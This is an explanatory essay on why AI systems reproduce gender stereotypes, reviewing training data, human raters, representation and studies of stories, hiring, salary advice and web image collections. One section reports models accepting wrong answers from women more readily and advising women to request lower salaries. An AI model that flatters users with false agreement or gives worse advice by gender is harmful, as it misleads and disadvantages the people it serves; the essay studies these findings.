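# Why AI systems reproduce gender stereotypes: training data, human judgement and unequal representation

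## The claim and three explanations for it

Gender bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is the tendency of AI systems to portray or treat women and men differently when the task gives no reason to do so. Much of it takes the form of gender stereotypes, which are general beliefs about what women or men are like or do, applied to individuals. The Turkish artist Beyza Doğuç encountered an example while researching a novel. She asked a text generator for a story about a doctor and a nurse, and it made the doctor a man and the nurse a woman. Further prompts produced similar results. UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, described her experience in its 2024 explainer *Artificial Intelligence and gender equality*.

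In June 2026, ahead of two UN meetings on AI in Geneva, UN Women warned that language models link women with home, family and children, and men with business, salary and career. In *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* (2026), the agency called results like these "the predictable output of AI systems trained on decades of unequal representation". Jayathma Wickramanayake, who leads its work on digital technologies, gave UN News a somewhat different explanation (Carmo, *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*, 2026). She said that models take their bias from decades of text that people wrote about people, but that the bias is also "a choice that we make over and over" in the data, in the rooms where people design the systems, and in government policy, since few national AI strategies mention gender.

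If stereotyped output follows predictably from old text, even a developer with the best intentions would get it, but if it is a choice, someone working now could choose differently, and it matters who that is. UN Women seems to accept both explanations, because it adds that women make up only 30 per cent of the AI workforce and that this gap compounds the problem. *How AI Fails Women* (2026), from the Gender Equity Policy Institute, lists four mechanisms, including learning from an unequal past and a feedback loop in which biased output becomes training data for the next model. A survey that UN Women cites found gender bias in 44 per cent of 133 AI systems, but that figure does not show what caused the bias.

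These statements mix three explanations. The training data may contain the stereotypes. The people who label data, rate outputs and build the systems may pass on what they grew up believing. Or women and men may appear in the training data in unequal numbers. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know who does what to a system, and when.

### From source material to output

Developers begin by collecting source material, which is the text, images and recordings that the training data will come from. Language models need web pages, books and forum posts, while image generators need pictures with captions. Hardly anyone made this material with AI in mind. Developers then remove duplicates, spam and pages they judge to be poor or offensive, so some of their own choices affect the data even at this stage.

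Some systems also need labellers, people who describe or categorise training examples, for instance by captioning photographs. A labeller captioning a photograph of a woman in a white coat could write either "nurse" or "doctor". Text generators mostly don't need labels early in training, because the text already contains the words they learn to predict.

In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual word a little more likely next time. After a great many repetitions, the model's probabilities resemble the frequencies in the text. The result, called the base model, continues text but does not yet answer questions reliably. If "she" usually follows "the nurse said that" in the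 data, the base model will tend to write "she" there too, even if no one intended it.

Everything after that is post-training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examines it stage by stage in OLMo 3, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released together with its training data and a copy of the model from each stage. The institute trained the base model first on about 2.1 million instruction-response pairs, then on preference pairs (two answers to the same request, with the better one marked), and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check.

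In many systems the preferences come from raters, people who judge which of a model's answers is better. Rating by hand is slow, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on these judgements. Its scores then guide post-training on far more examples than the raters could read. If the raters preferred warmer language in a letter about a woman than in a letter about a man, the reward model could learn that preference too, although nobody had asked the raters about it.

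When people use a language model, it gives a set of probabilities for each next word and the software usually draws from them. The same request can therefore produce different answers, and a single story about a nurse is weak evidence of a stereotype. For each of 106 occupations, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, therefore asked ten language models 75 times each for the opening of a story about a worker, and inferred the main characters' gender from their names. Translation leaves less room for variation. Hungarian has one pronoun, *ő*, for both "he" and "she". As Farkas and Németh (2020) explain in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a program that must give a single English version of "ő egy orvos" has to produce either "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", although nothing in the sentence indicates which is right.

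### What each explanation predicts

If the training data are the cause, a model's outputs should follow the counts in the data. The more often engineers in the training text are men, the more often the model should make its engineers men, and the same should hold for every other occupation. The skew should also already be present in the base model. Researchers can count co-occurrence, which is when two things, such as a woman and the word "nurse", appear in the same text or image-caption pair, at least where a developer has published the data. But a match between counts and outputs is fairly weak evidence, because raters who share the beliefs of the people who wrote the text would push the model towards the same pattern. The better test is to change the data, retrain the model, and see whether its outputs change accordingly.

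Human conditioning here means the gender beliefs that people acquire from upbringing and culture and bring to writing, labelling, rating or design. If labellers, raters or developers are the cause, bias should vary with who they are. For example, if two groups of labellers with different beliefs label the same photographs, models trained on each set of labels should differ. Bias should also appear at the stage where these people act. Raters come in after pretraining, so they cannot have caused a stereotype that is already in the base model, but they might have caused one that first appears after training on preferences. Even then, the cause may be the written instructions that raters usually follow rather than their upbringing.

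The influence of developers is harder to isolate, because they make decisions at every stage. The 30 per cent figure for women in AI work does not show how much developers contribute to the stereotypes. Evidence of their influence would be a difference in output between otherwise comparable systems built by teams with different proportions of women.

Representation means how often women and men appear in a body of data. If unequal representation causes the bias, a developer should be able to remove it by adding texts about women, or dropping texts about men, until the totals match. This prediction is the easiest to state and probably the most open to doubt, because texts with equal totals may still associate women with the home and men with the office.

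The three explanations overlap considerably. Unequal representation is a property of the data, so showing that it causes stereotyped output also shows that the data do. Human judgement can shape the data too, because people write the text. Farkas and Németh note that, in translation, both the number of women and men in an occupation and the way a society thinks and writes about it influence the training text. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, chose occupations for their test sentences by how strongly English speakers associate them with men or women, rather than by US labour statistics, because they expected training data to track perceptions more closely. If they are right, human conditioning reaches the model through the data before any labeller or rater is involved.

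"Data or people?" is a poor question because people's beliefs can reach a model through its data. An experiment can, however, separate the routes those beliefs take. The beliefs of those who wrote the source material arrive through the data, so changing the data would change their effect. The beliefs of raters and developers arrive later, and a researcher can look for them by holding the source material fixed and changing the people. Only this later route competes with the data explanation. Labels are hard to classify because they are both people's judgements and training data. The feedback loop that the Gender Equity Policy Institute describes blurs the distinction further, because once one model's output enters the next model's source material, the preferences of the earlier model's raters become data too. Representation is a separate explanation only in its narrow form, which holds that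 headcount alone produces the stereotypes.

### Biased compared with what

Bias is a departure from some benchmark, and for occupations researchers use three.

The simplest standard is equal shares, under which half the engineers in a model's stories should be women and half the nurses men. The argument for it is that the request gives no reason to choose either gender. Farkas and Németh reject this standard. They argue that most occupations are not evenly divided, so a machine translator that departs from 50:50 may only be reflecting society. They use "bias" only for a system that exaggerates existing segregation. This exaggeration is usually called amplification, meaning that the output is more skewed by gender than a stated baseline, such as the training data or the labour force.

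The labour-force baseline is the share of women in an occupation according to official statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it every year for the United States. In 2025 women were 47.1 per cent of all employed people, but 97.1 per cent of preschool and kindergarten teachers, 59.1 per cent of accountants and auditors, 42.9 per cent of lawyers and 20.3 per cent of software developers.

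Researchers using such figures must decide which country's to use and how to apply them. Farkas and Németh compared their translations with both Hungarian and US statistics, since the training text could have come from either society. Job titles do not always match official categories, so Gadhia and colleagues had to compare "scientist" with the whole of "life, physical, and social science occupations". The ideal translator that Farkas and Németh describe picks whichever gender is in the majority. By that rule, a program that translates every lawyer of unstated gender as "he" is unbiased on the US figures, even though only 57 per cent of those lawyers are men. A story generator can answer differently each time, so it could match the proportion instead.

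Bas (2024), in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, describes a dilemma over whether a model's output should match real-world statistics. Output with equal shares may not be truthful about the world, but output that matches the statistics could help to perpetuate the inequality in them. Gadhia and colleagues are cautious and use the US figures as a reference point, not as a target for models.

The remaining measure is what people believe about jobs, which researchers collect by survey. Farkas and Németh asked an online sample of 1,000 Hungarian adults to rate 20 occupations on a six-point scale from very masculine to very feminine. Carpenter was rated 98 per cent masculine. Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, used an earlier survey that had instead asked 281 respondents to estimate the actual proportions of women and men in each role. Rating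 how masculine a job seems is not quite the same as estimating the share of men in it, and the difference can be lost when researchers convert ratings into percentages. Chen and colleagues, for example, convert a 4 on a seven-point scale to 50 per cent male.

People's beliefs about gender are a bad target for a model's output, because a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce their stereotypes. They are more useful for finding out where a stereotype came from. When beliefs differ from the facts and the output matches the beliefs, the source is probably something that people wrote or judged.

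The yardsticks can differ widely, as they do for waiters. Garnham and colleagues report that respondents put the figure for waiters at 45 per cent, while official British data suggested 75. (Their sentence leaves it unclear which sex the figures count, but the ratios elsewhere in the paper are shares of women.) If a model makes 60 of every 100 waiters women, it has 10 too many women compared with equal shares, 15 too many compared with beliefs, and 15 too few compared with the labour force. By that last measure, a critic could describe the same stories as biased towards men. Part of the problem is the word itself, since *waiter* was once the male counterpart of *waitress* and at least one dictionary still defines it as a man.

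For most roles, beliefs are closer to the official figures. Across 290 roles, Garnham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.755 between believed and official shares, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The correlation rose to 0.849 when they excluded roles with doubtful official figures, often because the official category fitted the role poorly. The same three researchers later cautioned, in *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?* (2016), that the correlation does not prove that the beliefs come from the real shares. It also makes AI systems harder to test, because a model that tracks the labour force will tend to track beliefs as well. Only the occupations where the two diverge can show which it follows more closely.

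Studies disagree on whether models' gender associations are closer to US statistics or to people's beliefs. Bas gave five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini, one-sentence descriptions of workers and made them answer "male" or "female". All five were closer to the statistics. Chen and colleagues used free stories and ranked occupations from most male to most female. In all ten of their models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the ranking was closer to beliefs. The difference in tasks may explain part of the disagreement, and the choice of occupations may explain more. Bas used 404 entries for beliefs and 316 for statistics, so the two distances do not cover the same jobs, whereas Chen and colleagues matched their 106 occupations across both sources. Their comparison is therefore fairer, although both studies rely on belief ratings from 2003, which Bas concedes may be out of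 date.

The stories that Chen and colleagues collected also contained more women, on average, than would be expected from either labour statistics or beliefs. A model can therefore overrepresent women overall and still put occupations in the stereotyped order, so a study that reports only one of these facts will be misleading.

Testing the data explanation requires comparing a model's output with its training data, and none of the three yardsticks is a count of that data. A model could match the labour force exactly and still be evidence against the explanation, if the text it learned from had quite different proportions.

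## What tests of current systems find

The 44 per cent figure that UN Women cites comes from Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi of the University of California, Berkeley, who published it in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* in 2021. They collected publicly reported cases of biased AI going back to 1988 and found gender bias in 59 of "around 133 biased systems". The figure doesn't measure how common bias is in AI systems generally, because they included only systems already reported as biased.

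Later accounts dropped the qualification. EVE Programme's *44% of AIs contain gender bias* makes the mistake in its headline, and Carmo writes of "a study of 133 AI systems". The list is also a poor guide to stereotypes, because the most common harm Smith and Rustagi recorded was worse service, such as speech recognition that performs less well for women. They found that 28.2 per cent of the gender-biased systems reinforced stereotypes or prejudices. Rustagi and Smith's tracker, which appears to be the same collection, also includes two image datasets, which are not AI systems.

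Carmo also repeats a popular figure: when researchers asked language models to complete a sentence that began with a person's gender, about one response in five was sexist or misogynistic. Carmo doesn't name the researchers or the models. The most likely source is UNESCO's *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024), because the word associations that UN Women described in 2026 closely match that study's results as reported in Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* (2024). UNESCO tested GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3.5 (2022) and Llama 2 (2023). NDTV's *AI Tools By OpenAI, Meta Show Sexist Stereotypes, Says UNESCO* reported that GPT-3.5 was less biased than the other two. If the one-in-five figure does come from this study, the models were three to seven years old when UN Women repeated it in June 2026.

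More recent tests are a better guide, but none of those described below covers a model released in late 2026. The newest models they cover, including GPT-5.1 and OLMo 3, date from late 2025.

### Stories about talking animals

In a free-writing test, the researcher supplies an opening that leaves a character's gender unstated and studies how the model continues it. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) used talking animals in *Neutrality Bites* because they reasoned that developers had almost certainly trained models to be careful with stories about doctors and flight attendants, but probably not with stories about bears.

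The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.1 and OLMo 3 7B Instruct. They gave each model a line in which an animal says it must go somewhere and then arrives there, and asked it to continue the story in up to three sentences. They used seven animals and four destinations (river, farm, kitchen and store). They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the wording is, and ran every combination 50 times, which produced 23,800 stories. A program then identified which pronouns referred to the animal rather than to another character or object, such as a farmer or a jar of honey.

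The animal was neutral (called "it" or given no pronoun) in 57.2 per cent of the stories, "he" in 40.6 per cent and "she" in 2.2 per cent. Just over half of the female animals were cats. Of 3,400 bears, eight were female. The share of female animals was no higher in stories set in a kitchen (1.8 per cent), where the researchers had thought there might be more. The model's temperature setting made little difference.

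Two earlier datasets help interpret these numbers. For *Bears Will Be Boys*, an analysis that Walsh also worked on, Samora, Pera-McGhee and Diehm (2025) recorded the gender of more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular children's books. They also asked more than 1,300 people to continue the river story, without telling them the experiment's purpose. The last column below gives the male share after excluding neutral animals, calculated from the published percentages.

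| Who wrote the stories | Neutral or no pronoun (%) | Male (%) | Female (%) | Male share of gendered animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of children's books | 2.6 | 66.1 | 31.3 | 68 |
| People, river story | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 75 |
| Six models, river story | 65.6 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 92 |
| Six models, all settings | 57.2 | 40.6 | 2.2 | 95 |
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 90 |
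| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 97 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 97 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 99 |

The fairest comparison is between the two river rows, because people were given no other destination. In those rows, the models made the animal male less often than people did, but they almost never made it female. Finkley and colleagues write that the models were six times less likely than people to produce a female character, but that figure compares the models' stories about all four destinations with people's stories about the river. For river stories alone, the models were just under five times less likely to do so, which is still a large gap.

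Neutral wording explains much of this, because the models used it unevenly. In the river stories, they left 98.7 per cent of birds and 88.6 per cent of cats without a gender, while human writers did so for 64.2 and 52.7 per cent. The models left dogs without a gender less often than human writers did. Birds, ducks and cats are the only common animals that children's books make female more often than male, so the models were most neutral about two of the animals that writers most readily call "she".

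Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers use neutral language to counteract known gender bias in their models. Walsh called this a hypothesis and said of the companies' models that "we can only poke at them from the outside" (UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026)). The differences between GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5.1 fit the idea that training choices matter, but they don't show which choices. People also avoided gender in nearly half of their stories, so efforts to counteract bias may not be the only reason for neutral wording. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model. Researchers could use the published copies from its training stages to check when the neutral wording appears.

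The human sample also has limits. *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet, reached respondents by email and social media, and more of them were women than men. The books are a sample of popular titles, not a record of the models' training data.

A model that writes about girls and boys equally often could still describe them differently. *Biased Tales*, by Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, tested for this by stating the child's gender in requests for children's stories and comparing the results. When the main character was a girl, attributes related to appearance increased by 55.26 per cent compared with stories about a boy.

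### When the task forces a choice

A story can avoid pronouns, but other tests measure how likely a model is to use each one. The oldest kind uses template sentences about occupations in which only the pronoun changes. Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, used three collections of these sentences, WinoBias, Winogender and GenderLex. A typical GenderLex sentence is "The lawyer stated that the legal case was won by him", which they compared with the same sentence ending in "her". They measured the probability that the model gives each pronoun. Each sentence needs only one pass through the model because no text is randomly sampled.

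Three people and an expert had marked which version of each sentence was stereotyped. On GenderLex, the six models agreed with these labels in roughly 61 to 73 per cent of cases. The models, which included Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, were all open and had between six and nine billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The result may therefore not apply to the large commercial models.

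Sabir and colleagues mainly examined whether the models' confidence was justified. If a model gives "he" a probability of 80 per cent in a hundred sentences, "he" should be right in about 80 of them. Gemma 2 did worst by this measure, and they call it a high risk for deployment. But an answer counts as right when it matches people's judgement of the stereotype, so a low error means that the model's confidence tracks human prejudice. Gemma 2 was overconfident, but it also followed the stereotypes least. On WinoBias, it agreed with the human labels 50.9 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

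In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to guess the gender of 958 patients at a French university hospital from their social histories, which record things like occupation, marital status and smoking. French marks gender on most job titles, so the researchers rewrote each one in a double form, such as "infirmier/infirmière" for a nurse. The models answered on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male) and could choose 4 for uncertain.

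The Llama models leaned strongly towards guessing male, although only 52 per cent of the patients were men, while the Qwen models mostly showed little preference for either gender. Most models followed familiar stereotypes, associating manual workers with men, and homemakers and lower-level office, sales and service staff with women. Models also associated smoking and drinking with men. The three models adapted for medicine were slightly more biased than the general models they came from, which is worrying because hospitals would use such models.

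A departure from 4 isn't necessarily an error. Some occupations have far more men than women, and a person asked to guess would use that. Nine university participants did the same task on 100 of the records and made broadly the same associations as the models. Five guessed along stereotyped lines and four mostly stayed neutral, so even a small group with similar education disagreed on whether to guess.

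Translating from English, like translating from Hungarian, can force software to choose a gender. Smith and Rustagi noted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (SSIR) that software had historically translated "the doctor" and "the nurse" into Spanish as "el doctor" (masculine) and "la enfermera" (feminine). Displaying both forms would avoid the problem in a single sentence, but would soon make a long document unreadable.

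Image generators are in a similar position, because a picture of a nurse usually shows someone viewers take for a woman or a man. An auditor generates many pictures from the same request and counts how many seem to show women and how many men, so a person or program has to judge gender from appearance. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues concluded in 2023 that easily accessible image generators amplify demographic stereotypes on a large scale. The generators they examined are now at least three years old, so their conclusion is better evidence about systems of that period than about current ones.

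### Hidden associations

Many models now give unobjectionable answers to direct questions about women and men, so researchers have borrowed from psychology to find out whether gender associations remain. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can, with two categories sharing each key. Most people are quicker when men share a key with career words and women with family words than when the pairs are swapped. Psychologists take the delay as a sign of an association that the person may not endorse.

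In the simplest version for language models, which doesn't measure speed, the researcher gives the model a list of words such as "home" and "salary" and asks it to put a woman's or a man's name next to each. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this test and calculates the score by adding the proportions of stereotyped pairings among the family words and the career words, then subtracting 1. If a model pairs seven of eight family words with the woman's name and six of eight career words with the man's, it scores 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. A model whose pairings were unrelated to the stereotype would score about zero. Models still show substantial bias on such tests after safety training, and the study found that letting them reason before they answer reduces it in some cases.

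Lee and Lai (2025) came closer to the original test in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and the number of tokens in those steps can stand in for a person's reaction time. Lee and Lai told each model which pairing to use, for instance "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", and then asked it to sort a name such as Steve. In the other condition, they reversed the instruction. The instruction determined the right answer, and they measured how much reasoning the model produced before giving it.

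One study used ten tests, three of them about gender: career against family, mathematics against arts, and science against arts. In all three, OpenAI's o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 8B used more tokens when the instruction went against the stereotype. Across all ten tests, o3-mini needed 53 per cent more tokens for the unexpected pairings, while DeepSeek-R1 showed much smaller effects.

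Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite, using about 67 more tokens on the career and family test when the instruction matched the stereotype. The other two gender tests gave similar results. Lee and Lai think that its safety training is probably responsible. Claude discussed the task's connection with bias in its reasoning in 88 per cent of cases, against less than 4 per cent for the other models whose reasoning they could read. Refusals can't explain the reversal on gender, because nearly all of them came in the tests about race and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. But Lee and Lai admit a gap in the safety explanation, because Claude mentioned the Implicit Association Test by name mostly when the instruction went against the stereotype, which is when it used fewer tokens.

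The extra tokens indicate that a model has learned an association, whether or not it is harmful. All five models also produced more tokens when told to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the extra tokens should not be read as prejudice. For gender, the test shows that four of the five models had learned the usual associations and that going against them took more computation. It does not show whether the same models would treat a woman differently in a real task.

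### Replies to different ways of writing

These tests all look at how a model depicts people, while *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) examines whether a model serves its users equally well.

The researchers began with 427 real requests for workplace writing: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request twice, once with features that linguists have found more often in women's English and once without them. These features included hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" in place of "I", and adjectives like "lovely". The researchers sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model, all well behind the current generation.

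The woman-associated versions tended to get replies that were easier to read and used shorter words, and GPT-4's replies were also less formal. The pattern was clearest for emails and weak for resignation letters, of which there were few. Word count differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails, although the replies were also shorter according to the paper's summary. The replies did not differ in politeness, even though the woman-associated requests contained at least seven times as many polite expressions.

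Van Koevering and Field tested whether the models were only copying the style of the request. The complexity of a request accounted for at most 34 per cent of the variation in the complexity of the reply, and usually much less. When they added an instruction to sign off with a typical woman's or man's name, the name made no measurable difference to the reply. Van Koevering said in an interview for *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) that an AI judge asked to compare replies usually rated those to the man-associated requests as more authoritative and competent.

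The paper suggests that models may use writing style as a proxy for the user's gender, but it seems at least as likely that they respond to the style itself. If they were using style to infer gender, an explicitly female name should also have had some effect. If they respond to style alone, a man who hedges gets the same treatment as a woman who does. Women would still be worse off on average if they hedge more, but the cause would not be a belief about women.

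Part of the difference may also come from the requests. In the paper's example, one version tells the model to compose an email and the other says "Let's compose an email together". The reply to the second opens with a friendly offer of help, which could lower the formality score even if the email itself were no less formal. The rewritten requests also combine several features, whereas in a large collection of real requests only 5.1 per cent contained a hedge and 0.66 per cent a tag question. The average effect on women who use these systems is therefore probably smaller than in the experiment.

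The stakes would be higher if a model were judging the writer. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes a test of this, in which a model rates job candidates whose answers have the same content but differ in hedging. Writing the hedges is difficult because they must sound like a manner of speaking and not like ignorance of the subject, which an employer could reasonably mark down.

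### Hiring, grading and pay

Models that judge or advise people do not consistently favour one sex. Dunham reports a University of Washington study of résumé screening in which three language models, tested across nine occupations, selected men's and women's names at equal rates in only 37 per cent of 27 tests. An and colleagues (2025) had models score résumés, and Rozado (2025) had them choose between candidates. Both found that the models favoured women. Pirate Wires' *AI shows bias against men in hiring, study finds* (2025) used such a result to attack what it called an "entrenched narrative" that AI is biased against women.

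The Washington study used retrieval, in which a model ranks documents by how closely they match a query such as a job description. This ranking depends directly on which words and names the model has learned to associate. A chatbot that scores candidates has usually been trained to treat people fairly, which may push its answers in women's favour. That would explain the disagreement, although nobody has shown it by running both methods on the same résumés with the same underlying model.

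*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested largely the same models on three different tasks. The models, all from 2024, included Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B. In the first task, the researchers told the model that it was a woman, a man or some other kind of person, and had it answer multiple-choice questions. The assigned identity made almost no difference, and only two of 720 comparisons remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

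In the second task, the *user* was a woman or a man who asked whether an answer was correct. Wherever the researchers found a significant difference, the model accepted the woman's answer more often. This included wrong answers, so the difference doesn't obviously help women, because a student who is told that a wrong answer is right learns something false.

In the third task, a user applying for a job in Denver asked what salary to request. The researchers repeated each question 30 times for five fields and two levels of seniority, and in several cases the models told women to ask for substantially less than men. Of all the comparisons, 27.8 per cent were significant, but this figure also covers comparisons between ethnic groups and between kinds of migrant. The design implies that only one comparison in ten was between women and men.

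### Why the direction depends on the test

The same models agreed more readily with women and advised them to ask for less money. One possible reason for the difference is that text about salaries is full of real pay gaps, which a model can easily reproduce when asked for a single dollar figure. There is no comparable pattern in whether women or men are more likely to pick option C, so a general tendency to encourage women, if training has produced one, could affect the model's answers more in that task. Sorokovikova and colleagues did not test this explanation.

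GPT-4o shows the same kind of split in its fiction. It was one of the ten models whose stories about workers contained, on average, more women than labour statistics would predict, but its animals were male fourteen times as often as female. If Finkley and colleagues are right that developers have worked on stories about occupations and overlooked animals, both results could come from a correction that covers only the cases developers considered.

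Counting the same stories differently can reverse a ranking of the models. Mistral made 27.9 per cent of its animals male, far fewer than GPT-5.1 did, so by that measure it looks like one of the fairer models. But 99 per cent of the animals it gave a gender were male, the highest share of the six models. A parent who wants fewer automatic "he"s would prefer Mistral, although GPT-5.1's stories have about nine times as many female animals.

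In a hiring test, "favouring women" means that a woman gets a better score and perhaps a job, while in a story test it often means only that more of the characters are women.

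## How women and men appear in the source material

Women may appear less often than men in the text and images that developers draw training data from, which is called unequal representation. Women may also appear in different roles from men, which is a difference in association. Association is how strongly a gender goes together with a role, trait or word, given how often each appears.

### Fewer women, or women in different roles

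A body of text can mention women and men equally often and still mention far more men than women as engineers. Suppose a text mentions men 60,000 times and women 40,000 times, and that 850 of the mentions of men and 150 of the mentions of women are of engineers. A developer could equalise the totals by counting each mention of a woman 1.5 times. The 150 mentions of women engineers would then count as 225, and the female share of engineers would rise from 15 per cent to 225 / (225 + 850), or about 21 per cent.

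Women are 40 per cent of the people in this text, so they would also be 40 per cent of the engineers if gender and occupation were unrelated, but they are only 15 per cent. Unequal totals therefore explain the drop from 50 per cent to 40, and the association between gender and occupation explains the much larger drop from 40 to 15. Unequal totals can't explain the stereotype of the female nurse, because a shortage of women would by itself make most nurses men. If most nurses are women in a text that mentions more men than women, the text must contain an association between women and nursing.

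*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines both faults as numbers. Representation bias is the largest gap between a group's share of the data and the share that the developer wants. In the example, women's share is 0.4, so with a target of 0.5 the representation bias is 0.1. Association bias is the largest difference between groups in how often a label, such as an occupation, applies to them. Engineers make up 0.375 per cent of the mentions of women (150 / 40,000) and 1.417 per cent of the mentions of men (850 / 60,000). The difference is only about one percentage point because engineers are rare in the text, but a man in it is almost four times as likely as a woman to be an engineer. Counting each mention of a woman 1.5 times removes the representation bias but does not change the association bias, because the number of female engineers and the total number of women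 both rise by half, to 225 and 60,000.

The developer could instead count each woman engineer about 5.7 times and leave everyone else's count unchanged. Women would then make up half the engineers, but the total for women would rise by only 700, to 40,700.

Real collections have these faults in different proportions. *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025) reports that women received 39.5 per cent of the pronoun mentions in 10,019 news texts from 2023, almost the same share as in the example. It found little sign of a difference in wording, however. For every 100 mentions of women there were 11.9 stereotypically feminine words and 8.1 masculine ones, and for every 100 mentions of men there were 10.8 and 8.5. Word counts are a crude test, because they would miss a tendency to quote men as experts and women as bystanders. By contrast, Gadhia and colleagues found that words for women outnumber words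 for men in a dataset that the Allen Institute for AI used for post-training, so a shortage of women can't be the source of any stereotype that a model learns from it.

Efforts to balance a dataset by gender can still leave differences between the passages about women and those about men. GAP is a set of Wikipedia passages for testing whether software can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Its compilers chose more passages about women, which *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) calculates raised the female share from 25 to 42.8 per cent. But the passages about women sometimes contained more names that the software could confuse, partly because Wikipedia often gives a woman's maiden name as well as her married name.

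### A collection of web images

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Researchers use it to train models that match or generate pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the apparent gender of the people in it. One program detected the people and drew a box around each. Three AI models then sorted a sample of three million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. The researchers built a set of 100,000 examples from the boxes on which the models agreed, and trained a classifier on it. They used this classifier to label almost 200 million people in 107.5 million images, after excluding people who were too small to judge.

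Two people checked 648 of the images and found no case in which the classifier had labelled a man as a woman or vice versa. It sometimes assigned a gender, apparently based on clothing, when the checkers thought the picture was unclear.

The classifier labelled about 42 per cent of the detected people male and 35 per cent female. Excluding unclear and mixed cases, men make up about 55 per cent. Girrbach and colleagues write that this imbalance explains why image models treat men as the default gender. They did not test that claim, and a 55 per cent majority seems rather small to produce such a default unless associations also contribute.

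Only 17 per cent of the images show both women and men. When a picture contains only men, every word of its caption is paired with men, because the caption describes the whole picture. A model has many such pictures to learn from.

The researchers used pointwise mutual information to measure how strongly each topic was associated with women or men. This is the logarithm of P(group, topic) / (P(group) × P(topic)), which compares how often a group and a topic occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. In the engineering example, 400 women engineers would be expected but only 150 appear, so the ratio is 0.375. Its logarithm is negative, which indicates that women and engineering occur together less often than chance would predict. In LAION-400M, sports such as hockey and martial arts were associated with men, while culture, archaeology and traditional music were associated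 with women. Among people whom a second classifier labelled white, typical topics were motor racing and management for men, and beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers for women.

These topics come from new captions that an AI model wrote for each person, so some of the associations may come from that model rather than the web. The original captions are more reliable evidence, and they contain associations that are unflattering to men. In images whose captions included one of 63 words about crime, men's share was 57 per cent above its usual level. Among captions that were not neutral in tone, 33 per cent of those for men were negative, against 21 per cent for women. Gender associations in the collection also appear, to a large extent, in models trained on it or on similar data.

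### Women shown as younger than men

Job titles and headcounts don't show whether the source material is accurate about the women it includes. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, published in *Nature*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined age because it has a true value to compare the source material with. If women managers are consistently younger in images than in offices, the images misrepresent their age, though a single image of a 30-year-old manager isn't a distortion in itself.

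The researchers took 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", from a database of English words. In August 2020 they collected the first 100 Google Images results for each. Three online workers judged the gender of each face and put it in one of seven age bands, such as 25–34 or 35–54. The researchers then added pictures from Wikipedia and existing datasets, for a total of nearly 1.4 million images and videos. Women were younger than men in every collection. The table gives some of the age gaps.

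| Images | Source of the ages | Women younger by |
|---|---|---|
| Google Images, 3,434 categories | Judgements by online workers | 0.37 of an age band |
| Wikipedia, 1,251 categories | Judgements by online workers | 0.71 of an age band |
| Celebrities on the film site IMDb | Dates of birth and of photographs | 6.5 years |
| Celebrities on Google Images | Dates of birth and of photographs | 5.35 years |
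| Celebrities on Wikipedia | Dates of birth and of photographs | 3.27 years |

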